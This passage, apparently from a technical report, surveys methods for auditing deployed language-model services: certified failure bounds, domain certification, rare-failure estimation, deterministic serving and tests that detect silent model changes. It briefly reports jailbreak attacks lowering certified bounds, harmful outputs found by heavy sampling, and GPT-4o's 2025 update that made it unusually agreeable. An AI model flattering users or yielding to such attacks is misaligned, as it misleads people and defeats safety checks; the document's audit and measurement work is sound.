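Wang and colleagues argue that fixed attack lists can seriously underestimate the risk, but their evidence is mixed. They compared each certified lower bound with the success rate of fixed five-question attacks on the same goal. The bound was more than five points higher in 38 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and rule for Mistral Large, and in only 2 for gpt-oss-120b. With 50 draws, the comparison can detect only large gaps.

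### A limit that holds for every prompt

Domain certification, a way to keep a model on topic, needs no distribution over prompts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, build the limit into the system itself. Their method, VALID, adds a small second model, the guide, which they train only on text about the permitted topic. It works in three steps:

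1. The main model drafts an answer *y* to the prompt *x*.
2. The software compares two probabilities. $L(y|x)$ is the main model's probability of writing this exact answer, and $G(y)$ is the guide's probability of writing it without seeing the prompt.
3. If $L(y|x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, the system sends the answer. Here *N* is the answer's length in tokens and *k* sets how strict the test is. Otherwise the main model drafts another answer, and after *T* failed attempts the system declines to reply.

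Whatever the prompt, the probability that the system sends a given answer is then at most

$$T \times 2^{kN} \times G(y)$$

The limit follows from the test in step 3. If an answer fails the test, the system never sends it. If it passes, the main model has at most a $2^{kN} G(y)$ chance of drafting it on each attempt, and there are at most *T* attempts. The prompt does not appear in the formula, so an attacker cannot raise the limit by rewording the prompt. Suppose the guide gives an off-topic answer of 20 tokens an average probability of 1% per token. With *k* = 5 and one attempt, the limit is $(32 \times 0.01)^{20}$, or about one in eight billion.

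LLMCert-B bounds an average over declared prompts by sampling them, so an unlucky sample can make its bounds wrong. VALID's limit covers every possible prompt and has no confidence level, because it follows from how the system works. But it applies to one exact answer at a time, and the small probabilities of countless off-topic answers can add up. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total, so they report the highest limit in a finite collection of off-topic texts. If the collection contains 100,000 texts, a highest limit of one in 100,000 does not rule out an off-topic answer every time.

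The protection also makes the assistant less useful. In a medical test with Llama 3 8B, now an old model, a limit of one in 100,000 made the system reject 15% of genuine medical answers. Its score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At a limit of one in ten billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

VALID cannot check whether an on-topic answer is correct. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that replies "Once a year." This is a good answer if the user asked how often a tax report is due, but a terrible one if they asked how often to shower, and the guide's only input is the answer. For the benefits assistant, VALID could make tax-fraud plans or recipes very unlikely, but it could not reliably exclude a wrong appeal deadline, because the wrong answer would look much like the right one.

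### Whether a chosen distribution proves anything

The main objection to certifying over a distribution is that the guarantee holds only for the distribution somebody chose. In LLMCert-B's results, Mistral 7B had average bounds of 92–100% with random prefixes and 22–42% with mixtures of jailbreaks on the same 250 sentences. A provider could publish only the first result, and the certificate would still be statistically correct.

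Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generated prompts from the vocabularies of several language models and estimated how often the prompts made other models produce extremely long or repetitive output. The estimates varied substantially with the vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues describe them as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the problem occurs in real use.

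The reply to this objection is that critics can at least dispute a declared distribution. A fixed list is also somebody's choice, but it rarely comes with an account of how common each question is. If the auditor publishes the sampling procedure, a critic can change a weight that looks wrong and repeat the audit. The critic can also work out how much an error in the weights could matter. If no question is more than five times as common in real use as in the declared distribution, the failure rate in real use is at most five times the certified bound. This reply is convincing only if the auditor publishes the procedure itself, because critics can't check a phrase such as "typical user questions".

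The calculation fails for inputs that the distribution leaves out. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, even a tiny one. An input might then be a million times more common in real use than in the audit, so the certified failure rate would have to be extremely low to be useful.

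### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Direct sampling cannot certify such low rates at a reasonable cost. To show that an assistant fails less than once in a million draws, the auditor needs about three million draws without a failure. At Żatuchin's estimate of half a cent per call, that would cost $15,000 before any grading. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion draws would cost $15 million. These rates matter for large services. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output would produce about one a day at a million queries a day.

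Failures can also be rare among the outputs for a single prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its top-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

A standard way to estimate a rare failure rate is importance sampling, in which the auditor draws more of the cases likely to fail, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. Suppose one benefits enquiry in 10,000 involves a foreign pension. The auditor tests 1,000 foreign-pension enquiries and 1,000 others, and finds 100 failures, all on foreign pensions. The estimated overall failure rate is 10% of one in 10,000, or one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 draws, on average, to find one failure.

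But this is an estimate, not a certified bound. Importance sampling measures failures where the auditor knows to look for them. None of the 1,000 draws from the other enquiries failed, but that shows only that those enquiries fail less than 0.3% of the time, so the certified bound on the overall rate is still about 0.3%.

Angell and colleagues applied the idea to outputs. They altered a model's internal values to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods use the model's internals, so an outside auditor of a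 commercial service could not normally run them.

Wu and Hilton tested whether such methods recover known probabilities by estimating how often a particular token would score highest in three tiny language models, using eight artificial input distributions. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method was limited to only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that fit a curve to the model's internal values and extrapolate it, and then by direct sampling.

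That ranking depended on a correction that requires knowing the true probabilities, which an auditor would not. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this correction. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the leading extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the extrapolation method performed best. A safety audit should apply the same penalty, because an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

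Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of splitting, which reaches a rare failure in stages. The auditor keeps the worst tenth of the inputs, creates variations that are at least as bad, keeps the worst tenth of those, and so on. Six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million. Eshra and colleagues used splitting on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals, and needed as few as 200 queries for an estimate. However, their calculation assumes that a prompt always gives the same output. If outputs vary, a prompt can be kept because of one unusually bad answer.

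Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behavior, take the ten highest and fit a straight line to them on a suitable scale. The line implies that the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 10 prompts fails once in 10,000 runs and the worst of 100 fails once in 1,000, the forecast is 0.56% for the worst of 1,000 and 5.4% for the worst of 100,000. This method again requires repeated runs or access to token probabilities.

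Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now superseded. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, far more often than the 5% that a 95% upper bound allows, so these forecasts cannot serve as certified bounds. The forecasts also depend on later prompts coming from the same distribution, and the researchers tested them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. An auditor can still use them to decide which questions need more runs, and can report them separately from the certificate.

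## Making outputs repeat exactly

The operator of the benefits assistant could try to remove the variation instead of having an auditor measure it. If each of the 200 questions always produced the same output, one run of each would give the exact fixed-set failure rate, and the other 3,800 runs would be unnecessary. An operator that runs a model on its own hardware can get very close to repeating outputs exactly, but the result applies only to a service that runs the same way.

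### Three techniques and what they leave

Greedy decoding always chooses the highest-scoring token, which is what most software does at temperature 0. It removes the random draw but not the effects of rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that these effects are worst in models that reason before answering, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

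With a fixed seed, the model still samples tokens but uses the same random numbers each time. Rounding can still change the output, because it slightly shifts the range of random numbers that selects each token, and a number near the edge of a range may then select a different token. The serving software also has to tie the random numbers to the request. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoRun* that a request can move to another position in the batch while the model is answering it, and must get the same random number there.

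Batch-invariant serving stops other customers' requests from affecting the rounding. Zhao and colleagues use a sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, to show how batch size changes the order of addition. When the batch contains one request, the software splits the sum between two parts of the chip and calculates (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When it contains four requests, each part calculates whole sums, adding the numbers from left to right.

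Suppose the score for "Yes" is the sum of four numbers, 10, 0.04, 0.04 and −10, and the machine keeps three significant digits. The exact sum is 0.08.

- On a quiet server, 10 + 0.04 rounds to 10, and 0.04 − 10 is −9.96. The total is 0.04.
- On a busy server, 10 + 0.04 rounds to 10, adding another 0.04 gives 10 again, and subtracting 10 leaves 0.

If the score for "No" is 0.02, greedy decoding produces "Yes" on the quiet server and "No" on the busy one. Batch-invariant software always adds in the same order, so both servers would give the same answer, though the total they compute might not be the exact sum.

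| Technique | What it removes | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The random draw | Rounding, when two tokens are nearly tied |
| Fixed seed | Differences in the random numbers | Rounding, when a random number falls near a boundary |
| Batch-invariant serving | The effect of other requests on rounding | The random draw, the hardware and the software version |

An operator therefore needs batch-invariant serving and either greedy decoding or a fixed seed. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, shows an example of batch-invariant serving with a fixed seed of 42 and a temperature of 0.7. According to another page, *Reproducibility*, vLLM promises repeatable outputs only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version.

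### How well batch-invariant serving works

Software labelled "batch-invariant" is not always so. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM and a similar mode in SGLang, another serving program. They varied conditions that should not affect the output, such as the other requests in the batch or whether the server processed a long prompt in one piece or several, and checked whether the model's raw token scores were identical down to the last bit.

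With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching scores in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, the scores matched in only 209 or 447, depending on which routine the mode used for part of the calculation. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and the mode is still in beta. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the text unchanged, so a user would notice differences less often than the scores differ.

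Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program and used proof-checking software to show that its scores depend only on the request and a fixed configuration. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof is stronger evidence than any number of matching runs, although it assumes, among other things, that the compiler works correctly. An auditor without such a proof can rely only on matching runs, and 20 identical outputs are still consistent with a 14% chance that the next one will differ.

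Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Making outputs repeat exactly raised the time Thinking Machines needed to generate 1,000 short texts on one GPU from 26 seconds to 42. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant serving could cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. They propose a method that slows the server less, which processes each prompt alone and then fills the batch with dummy requests to keep its size constant. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server where a single request that needs deterministic output forces the whole batch onto the slower routines, cutting throughput by 56%.

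These drawbacks would hardly matter for an audit of 4,000 runs alone, but the public service would also have to run in the same mode for the audit result to apply to it.

### Suzuki's pipeline

Suzuki built a complete document-assessment system whose outputs repeat exactly, and tested it in October 2026. The system reads documents, splits them into passages, finds the six passages most relevant to a requirement and uses Gemma 4 31B to assess whether they show that a medical device meets that requirement. It then checks the model's quotations against the source and records the result. The model runs on vLLM with greedy decoding and batch-invariant serving.

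The main test used 337 public FDA documents on blood glucose meters and produced 776 assessments. Suzuki then repeated the whole process under conditions that should not affect the result, including starting from an empty database, interrupting the work, reversing the order of the documents, sending up to 16 requests at once, using another machine with the same GPU model and running on a later day. All 776 assessments and every intermediate result were byte-identical every time. Of the 776 written explanations, 746 were different from one another, so the system was not repeating one stock answer.

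Other parts of the system had to be deterministic as well as the language model. When the program that reads scanned pages ran without batch-invariant serving, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents. Elasticsearch, a common search program, returned different passages for 3 of 33 queries after the same index was rebuilt in the same order. If the benefits assistant looks up payment rates before it answers, the operator has to make that search repeatable too.

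In a separate test of 350 requests, sent from eight sources at once, batch-invariant serving eliminated all variation in the outputs but increased the running time by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes. Without it, the full text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5.

The outputs no longer matched exactly when Suzuki moved the system to another GPU model, Nvidia's H100, with the same software and settings. The labels matched in 742 of 776 cases, but the model's full output matched in only 117. Eleven days later, a second H100 machine reproduced the first H100 run exactly, so the differences came from the GPU model and not random variation.

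A server setting also affected repeatability. Suzuki reduced the amount of prompt text that the server could process in one step from 16,600 tokens to 4,096. This changed nothing when the system handled one request at a time. When it handled eight at a time, two runs with identical settings differed on 143 of the 776 outputs. Auditors should therefore check repeatability under realistic load, because testing with one request at a time could miss the problem.

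All of this comes from one author, who works for GFLOPS, the company that sells the system, and has applied for a patent on it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the results. They are plausible, since the batch-invariant tests at Thinking Machines and Duke University also produced exact matches in some configurations, but an auditor should repeat the test before relying on a similar claim.

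### What exact repetition proves

A deterministic system can show what a change did, as well as that something changed. If the operator edits only the system prompt, running each question once is enough to list every answer the edit affected. Suzuki records a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) at every stage, so the first hash that differs shows where the change entered.

An auditor can also regenerate a record. Suppose an official used the assistant to refuse a claim, and the claimant appeals a year later. If the auditor gets the same text from the same inputs, this shows that the stored log is genuine and that the recorded configuration still behaves as it did. The auditor can then change one fact, such as the claimant's weekly hours, and see whether the answer changes.

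*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of making outputs repeat exactly. The study tested whether adding safety principles to an AI hazard-analysis tool's instructions made it cover more of the hazards that AI tools create. An early experiment seemed to show a jump to full coverage, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the work with deterministic settings. Repeated sampling could also have exposed the error, and would have shown how often such a jump occurs by chance.

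However, an auditor can know what caused a difference without knowing whether it matters. The change of GPU altered 34 of Suzuki's labels, and neither set of labels is known to be more accurate. Greedy decoding can also mislead anyone comparing two versions, because a small change in probability can completely reverse the output. If an update moves the probability of "Yes" from 51% to 49%, a greedy assistant switches from always answering "Yes" to always answering "No".

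A repeatable output can still be wrong. A system can satisfy the formal definition of determinism that Qin and colleagues use even if its scores and tokens differ from those the model should produce. Suzuki did not measure how many of the 776 assessments were right.

### Testing a different assistant from the one people use

A deterministic audit can also give the wrong failure rate. Suppose the assistant samples its answers in public use and, on one question, begins with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30%. "Yes" is correct, so three claimants in ten get bad advice. Greedy decoding chooses "Yes" every time. The auditor could run the question 299 times without a failure and certify a failure rate below 1%, which would be correct for greedy decoding but not for the sampled answers claimants receive.

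Suppose that on 20 of the 200 questions, the assistant fails 30% of the time when sampled but never under greedy decoding, and that it never fails on the other 180. The sampled assistant's failure rate on the fixed set is then 3%, or about 120 failures in 4,000 runs, but a greedy audit finds none.

Greedy decoding can also make an assistant look worse. If an answer begins with "No" 40% of the time, "Yes" 35% and "Possibly" 25%, and only "No" leads to bad advice, the assistant fails 40% of the time when sampled but every time under greedy decoding, which always picks "No". So no standard correction can turn a greedy result into a sampled failure rate.

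A fixed seed avoids this bias but gives only one draw per question. In the example with 20 weak questions, one seeded pass through the list would typically give between 4 and 8 failures. Repeating it with the same seeds would give the same number, which could make the result look far more certain than it is.

Seeds are also easy to manipulate. If a model fails a question 30% of the time, a provider who tries four seeds has a better than 99% chance of finding one that passes. The auditor should therefore choose the seeds before seeing any output.

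### Combining seeds with repeated runs

On a self-hosted model, the auditor can draw a different random seed for each of the 4,000 runs, sample at the temperature that the public service uses, and record every seed. The binomial bound on the failure rate still applies, and the auditor can reproduce any of the 120 failures exactly by sending its question and seed again.

Using the same 20 seeds for every question would be a mistake, because the same random numbers would help choose the tokens for all 200 questions and failures on different questions might occur together. In the worst case, all 20 weak questions would fail on the same seeds. The total number of failures would still average 120, but it could easily be 80 or 160. With independent draws, it would usually be between about 110 and 130.

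The default settings can cause a similar problem. vLLM uses a seed of 0 each time it starts unless the user sets another, so that results stay consistent between runs even when the temperature is above 0. An auditor who restarts the program before each of 20 passes could record the same outputs each time.

### Which option to choose

Suzuki argues that statistical consistency is enough for questions about a whole population, but that a recorded judgment is one decision about one case. This is a good argument for determinism in a benefits office that runs its own model to help decide claims, because an appeal there concerns one claimant's file rather than the average failure rate. The office would still have to measure how often the model is wrong. If the service itself uses greedy decoding and is batch-invariant, the auditor can do this with one run per question and use the remaining runs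 for other questions and wordings.

The office should also keep the outputs, because they will be the only exact record once no suitable machine is left. Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for medical devices for at least ten years, and Suzuki notes that a GPU model may not be available for that long.

Repeated sampling is better when the public service samples its answers and the agency wants to know how often people get bad advice. It also shows where the assistant is unsure. A question with a 70–30 split deserves attention even if the most likely answer is right, and greedy decoding doesn't show the split. Suzuki suggests that a deterministic system can still estimate uncertainty by changing the configuration, for instance by using another GPU. That would reveal answers that were nearly tied, but a rounding difference is far too small to reverse a 70–30 preference directly,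 so changing the seed would reveal that kind of split much more reliably.

Customers of commercial models often cannot make outputs deterministic. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommends not changing the sampling settings of any Gemini 3 model. Even when a model accepts a seed, its outputs may not repeat. In Suzuki's commercial tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna accepted a seed of 0, but their full output still varied on all 70 prompts.

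Customers therefore can't replay an output exactly or trace a single changed answer to a known cause, but the auditor can still certify a failure rate. Fixed settings also prevent the auditor from accidentally testing at a temperature that ordinary customers don't use.

The auditor should still record which settings the request left out, because defaults can differ between models. According to Anthropic, a request with no thinking setting runs without intermediate reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. An auditor who changed only the model's name in such a request would be testing a new model and a new reasoning mode at once.

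An agency that must be able to replay decisions will usually need to run an open-weight model on its own hardware. The choice of models may be limited, since Suzuki could not run one recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, in batch-invariant mode.

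## Checking that the audited model is still the one being served

The benefits certificate covers one configuration, so the auditor needs to know whether the provider is still serving it. The model's name is weak evidence of this. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that an audit of ordinary software can cite a hash of the exact file, which anyone can later use to check whether they have the same file. A hosted model's name only directs requests to a service, and the provider can change the configuration behind it. The certificate may then describe a configuration that no claimant can use.

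### Changes behind an unchanged name

Some documented changes were deliberate updates and others were mistakes. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2023 study that compared earlier and later releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart. The models had improved at some tasks and got worse at others. The releases were openly different, so the study is evidence that updates can make a model worse at some tasks, but not that OpenAI changed the models secretly.

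In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days, and that the model's name never changed. In three incidents that year, users of Grok on the social network X got a modified system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

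Faults in the serving software can last longer. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes two bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers. The first affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and the second affected three models from August 26 to September 5.

A case from spring 2026 involved the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes:

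- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a limit on answer length to the system prompt. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

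Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The interface developers use to reach the model directly was unaffected, so an auditor who tested only through that interface would have found nothing wrong. The benefits auditor should therefore send test questions through the same assistant that claimants use. Even then, an audit that starts every run in a new conversation would miss a bug that appears only after an hour's pause.

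### The hypothesis and the two errors

Since a single different answer may be due to chance, the auditor compares two samples of outputs, one from the time of the audit and one from now, and tests the null hypothesis that both come from the same output distribution:

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every test input } x \text{ and output } y$$

Here *P* gives the probabilities in the audited configuration and *Q* gives those in the current one. The test can raise a false alarm, reporting a change when there was none, or it can miss a real change. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. The chance of detecting a real change, called the test's power, depends on the size of the change and the number of outputs, so a test that raises no alarm does not prove that the model is the same.

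The auditor must collect the first sample during the audit, because once the provider replaces a closed model, no one outside the company can recreate that sample. The benefits auditor should keep the full texts of the 4,000 outputs, because pass-or-fail marks discard most of their information.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a test that needs only the text of the outputs. It compares a sample of outputs from the audited model with a sample from the served model, and checks whether outputs from different samples are as similar as outputs from the same sample.

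1. Draw several outputs for each prompt from both versions.
2. For each pair of outputs to the same prompt, calculate the share of positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Average this similarity over pairs from the first sample, pairs from the second, and mixed pairs with one output from each.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions.
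5. Run a permutation test, shuffling the outputs between the two samples. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Report a change if it is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

Suppose two outputs from the audit match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two current outputs, but an audit output and a current output match at only 58%. The distance is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.04. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

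In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 outputs per prompt, the test detected alterations with a median power of 77.4%. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, which saves money by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. These simulations compared tokens, but many services return only text. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead, the test always detected Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights but flagged the 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

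They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (separate addresses at which providers offered a model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced different output distributions from Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint differed, one of them by about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from the same Llama model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says Together had no access to the work before publication.

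Each of these tests cost less than a dollar. The benefits auditor could use the saved outputs as the first sample, then choose 25 of the 200 questions and draw 10 new outputs for each. At Żatuchin's price of half a cent per call, the 250 calls would cost $1.25.

### Ranking answers against the original weights

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one call to the service per prompt, but the auditor must have the original weights and run them locally.

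For each prompt, the auditor draws one output from the service and 100 from the local copy. The auditor uses the local model to rank each token in these 101 outputs among the possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and scores each output by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the service's output scores higher than 63 of the 100 local ones, its position among them is 0.63. When both models are the same, positions over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many fall near one end, the two models differ. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is.

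Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly sent some of its traffic to a cheaper version, and averaged each test's detection rate over every share from 0 to 100%. With 100 calls, the rank-based test averaged 39% to 64% for three 4-bit models, compared with 21% to 63% for the MMD test. Neither test worked well on 8-bit versions, where the rank-based test averaged 5% to 13%.

The rank-based test was less sensitive to trivial differences. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. The MMD test flagged this service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

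### Allowing for honest differences between providers

Two honest providers of the same open model may use different temperatures, default system prompts or penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether outputs fit any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. It measures how unlikely each output is under the claimed model, adjusts the temperature to make the whole batch as typical as possible, and counts the outputs that are still extremely unlikely. An ordinary difference in settings shifts the whole batch, but a provider that replaces a tenth of its answers leaves some of these outliers.

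On 26 endpoints that showed no sign of unusual settings, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the MMD and rank-based tests to allow for the same range of configurations, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. However, the new method almost never detected the previous release of one model when the developer's own platform served it with long answers.

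The benefits auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the service's current outputs with its earlier ones, since the earlier outputs already reflect the provider's settings. Checking whether a new host is serving the advertised model is harder.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. The model computes these probabilities before any random draw, and they contain much more information than a single drawn token. Chauvin and colleagues use them to monitor a service by sending the one-letter prompt "x" and requesting a one-token answer.

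The test averages each token's log probability over the responses from each period, takes the absolute difference between the two periods for each token, and averages those differences. Suppose the average for "The" moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and the average for "I" from −1.20 to −1.14. The differences are 0.12 and 0.06, so the test statistic is 0.09. A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would give 0.09 or more.

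To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by retraining them slightly, deleting weights or adding noise. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
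| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and correspond to one response per prompt each hour. The tests behind the AUC figures used ten responses per prompt from each version, so collecting that many after a change would take ten hours at that rate. Collecting ten responses per prompt every hour would raise the cost of log-probability tracking to about $1.40 a year.

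Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which partly explains the imbalance, but the rates of suspected changes also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 in 11.3 endpoint-years, compared with 34 in 31.5 for the other seven providers.

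None of the changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. With 6.9 endpoint-years of data, that result is still compatible with a rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, assuming changes occur independently.

The researchers had no ground truth to check the 37 against. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

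The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. It also cannot detect every change from a single token. A provider could, for instance, make answers shorter without changing how they begin.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by looking for what they call border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

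Inputs on which a model's top two tokens have equal scores can reveal small updates when sampled at low temperature. Under the softmax formula, each of the two tokens comes up half the time at any temperature. If an update raises one score by 0.05, that token's share rises only to 51% at temperature 1, which would take thousands of runs to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99%.

To find border inputs, the researchers send short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that give more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each border input as a reference and later check whether the same tokens still appear. If *k* tokens are exactly tied, the chance of a false alarm from $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones is at most

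$$k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

A false alarm occurs when one sample misses, by chance, a token that is still possible. With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, the probability of this is at most 25%, because three fair coin tosses come out the same one time in four. Ten new answers reduce it to 0.2%. A real change goes unnoticed with probability at most $a^{n_1} b^{n_2}$, where *a* and *b* are the fractions of the old and new tied tokens that the two versions share. If an update leaves only one of two tied tokens possible, this bound is $0.5^{50}$ with 50 reference answers, which is practically zero.

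The test collects three new answers to each of five border inputs and measures how far the answers have shifted. It reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year to run in full every hour. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67.

They found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 inexpensive endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected changes lasting at least four days on eight of them. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, a redirect on January 29, 2026 that sent requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Software that kept using the old name would have received the new model without an error.

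An auditor's choice depends mainly on what the service returns:

| Method | What it needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, plus saved outputs or the weights | Under $1 per test |
| Rank-based test | Text and the weights | 100 calls, plus 100 local runs per prompt |
| API-TAIL | Text and the weights | Under $0.16 per test, plus up to 8 minutes on a GPU |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year |
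| Border inputs | Text at or near temperature 0 | $2.20 a year |

Customers cannot set a low temperature on many commercial models. If the benefits assistant runs on one of these models and returns no log probabilities, the auditor will have to compare whole answers.

### What an alarm means

All these tests look for any difference in the outputs, and many differences are harmless. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found that MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Some pairs with a large MMD scored almost the same because both usually gave wrong answers, though different ones.

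A change that does matter may go undetected. If the assistant starts using last year's savings limit, a handful of answers will be wrong, but the model's response to "x" will be the same. A fault may also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their worst and went undetected for weeks. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, 20 test runs have only an 18% chance of including an affected request.

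The auditor should therefore respond to an alarm by rerunning the benefits questions and judging whether the change is acceptable. The auditor should also rerun the questions at regular intervals, even without an alarm. If a language model grades the answers, it should also re-mark some stored outputs from the original audit, because different marks on the same outputs would suggest that the grader has changed.

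### False alarms from hourly checks

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would raise about 438 alarms on an unchanged model. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that even over short periods, a common method that rechecks a moving average after every observation raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

The Bonferroni correction would keep the risk of any false alarm in the year at 5% by requiring a *p*-value below 0.00057% in each test. A test needs at least eleven responses from each period to reach that level. With ten from each, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 responses into two equal groups, and swapping the groups doesn't change the size of the difference, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2 in 184,756, or 0.0011%.

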